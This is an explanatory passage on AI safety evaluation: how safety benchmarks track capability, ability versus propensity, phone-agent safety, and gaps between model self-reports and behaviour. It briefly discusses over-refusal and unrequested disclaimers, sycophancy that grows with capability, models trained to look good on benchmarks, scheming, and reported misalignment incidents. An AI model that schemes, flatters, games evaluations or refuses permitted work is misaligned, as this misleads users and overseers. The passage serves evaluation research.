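About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than the capability benchmarks typically did with one another (0.68 on average). Whether a benchmark tracked capability could also depend on the formula used to score it. On a set of exam questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated 0.96 with accuracy, while another correlated 0.20.

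The researchers counted correlations below 0.40 as low, and they described the results for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy that way. But the correlation of −0.67 for sycophancy means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so it doesn't show that sycophancy is independent of capability. The cut-off is also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.68, and many of these models were related.

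A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. *Safetywashing* accepts that such properties will probably improve as models do, and recommends that safety researchers work on problems that greater capability won't solve. This is a good argument about where to put research effort and who deserves credit for progress, but users still benefit from the improvement.

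Evaluators can report both a model's score and how far it differs from the typical score of models with similar general capability. Suppose such models typically score 70 on a truthfulness test and a new model scores 78. A hospital choosing a model should look at the 78, while a regulator who wants to know whether the developer's safety training worked should look at the extra 8 points. Neither number measures overall risk, because a gain in capability that raises a truthfulness score may also give a model more knowledge about weapons.

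Later studies have found less consistent relationships. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often barely agree, so "safety" may relate to capability in several ways. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure in its original 21 models, but 0.07 in 19 newer ones. The estimate for all 40 was −0.16, with an interval that included −0.45, so the apparent change may be chance, but a correlation from one set of models may not apply to the next.

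The same audit gives some evidence that safety scores reflect developers' choices as well as capability. After the researchers adjusted for capability, models from different organizations still differed considerably in safety. The organization accounted for roughly 34 percent of the variation in ranks on the misalignment measure and 57 percent on a jailbreak measure. However, 11 of the 22 models with scores on one of the jailbreak tests refused every request, so that test could not distinguish among those 11.

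### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Google DeepMind's taxonomy includes deception and persuasion as abilities and leaves propensities to separate evaluation. This division is sensible because a model can be very good at deception and almost never deceive anyone. A higher score on a deception test means the model could do more harm if it tried to deceive people. To estimate how often it would try, evaluators have to observe what it does when it has a choice.

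Tests that only count harmful actions make it easy to confuse ability with propensity. Suppose a weak phone-use agent takes a relevant action in 40 percent of risky situations and chooses safely in half of those, so it causes harm in 20 percent overall. A stronger agent takes a relevant action in 90 percent of risky situations and chooses safely in 80 percent of those, so it causes harm in 18 percent overall. The agents look similarly safe, but the weak one would cause harm in 45 percent of risky situations if it became as capable as the strong one without choosing more carefully.

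*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe choices from incapability in eight models that operate phones. General performance correlated 0.91 with how often a model produced a relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.24 with how often it chose safely when it produced one. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 performed almost equally on ordinary phone tasks (53.0 and 52.8 percent), but Claude chose safely 88.0 percent of the time and MobileAgent 31.4 percent. With eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.24 correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so the contrast between these two models is better evidence than the correlation.

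*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities, found a similarly weak correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. *Safetywashing* treated ratings from the same site as an alignment benchmark and found that they correlated only 0.62 with general capability. A different measure of capability might therefore have given *PropensityBench* a different result.

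*LPS-Bench* (2026) tests how safely computer-use agents plan long tasks. Models that followed instructions better were generally safer, most clearly among proprietary models. The researchers suggest that safety training may be part of the reason, in which case capability alone would not produce the same benefit. They excluded runs that agents failed to complete, so the results measure the safety of completed runs and don't show how reliable the agents are.

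Propensities are harder to test than abilities, because evaluators need situations realistic enough to bring out a model's usual behaviour. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives this as a reason propensities remain difficult to measure. It includes one propensity test, which checks whether the model contradicts things it knows. Cotra makes the related point that outsiders can't easily tell from published alignment benchmarks whether training made a model better behaved or only better at the benchmarks.

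Claims about scheming combine ability and propensity. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, so a model that schemes must be able to plan and deceive, and must also tend to do so. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

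Reports on faculties can go wrong in the same ways. The small Claude model that kept building its farm in Turn Bench makes a memorable anecdote about inflexibility, but to tell inflexibility from poor arithmetic, evaluators would need many games and a version in which continuing to build was the right choice. They would also need a theory that predicts when an inflexible model will fail and when it won't.

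The warning about anecdotes applies less to harm that has already happened. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. A developer has good reason to respond to such an incident whether or not the model was scheming. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since better tests of planning won't help much if the model was following a badly specified goal.

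### Asking models about their own behaviour

The easiest way to measure a propensity is to ask the model about it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the answers match the models' behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, so a mismatch might have arisen because human traits don't suit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times.

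A factor analysis gave five traits, each with a reliability of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses for the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and language-model ratings |
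|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (caution, refusing ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (originality, confident opinions) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, extra offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions revealed little about how they behaved. Average agreement was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even moderate agreement overall. Guardedness, the trait closest to safety, is the most informative case because human ratings were more reliable for it than for any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

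The results for single traits are less certain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The mismatch could also be a method effect, since the models described themselves in a questionnaire and people rated them on open-ended chat. Even within the questionnaire, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

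Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of one's own behavioural tendencies as part of metacognition, so these results are also relevant to metacognition. A model could detect its wrong answers well and still describe its own level of caution poorly.

Asking another language model to check the self-reports isn't a safe substitute for human ratings. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Still, an evaluator who used only language-model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked reasonably well for this trait.

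### What to report beside a faculty score

*Safetywashing* recommends that every new safety evaluation report its correlation with general capability. Readers also need to know what the model did, how precise the score is and what decision it can support. The table shows how a report could present this for a score labelled "metacognition". In this invented example, a hospital wants to use the model for medical questions.

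| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task, format and scoring rule | Stated confidence from 0 to 100 on 600 written medical questions, scored by AUROC |
| Score, uncertainty and number of errors | 0.74 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.79), based on 150 wrong answers |
| Effect of prompts and settings | 0.70 to 0.76 across five prompts, all at the highest reasoning effort |
| Agreement with a different test of the faculty | Correlation of 0.35 with decisions to withdraw answers, across 30 independent models (95% interval −0.01 to 0.63) |
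| Relation to general capability | Correlation of 0.60 across the same models; this model scores 0.03 above the level expected from its capability |
| Related propensity | Asked for a doctor's check on 71 percent of its wrong answers in 2,000 simulated consultations |
| Supported use and date of expiry | Sending low-confidence answers to a doctor; retest after any further training |

From these details, the hospital could see that the score supports sending low-confidence answers to a doctor, provided the threshold also works on the hospital's own cases. It could also see that the model may not withdraw a low-confidence answer, and that nearly three in ten wrong answers would reach a patient if the hospital relied on the model to ask for help.

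When evaluators use the score to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, they should also state in advance which result would invalidate the argument. For a harmful plan with ten independent steps, they might choose a success rate of 50 percent on each step. A model at that level would complete the whole plan only about 0.1 percent of the time, so they would have to reconsider while success was still very unlikely.
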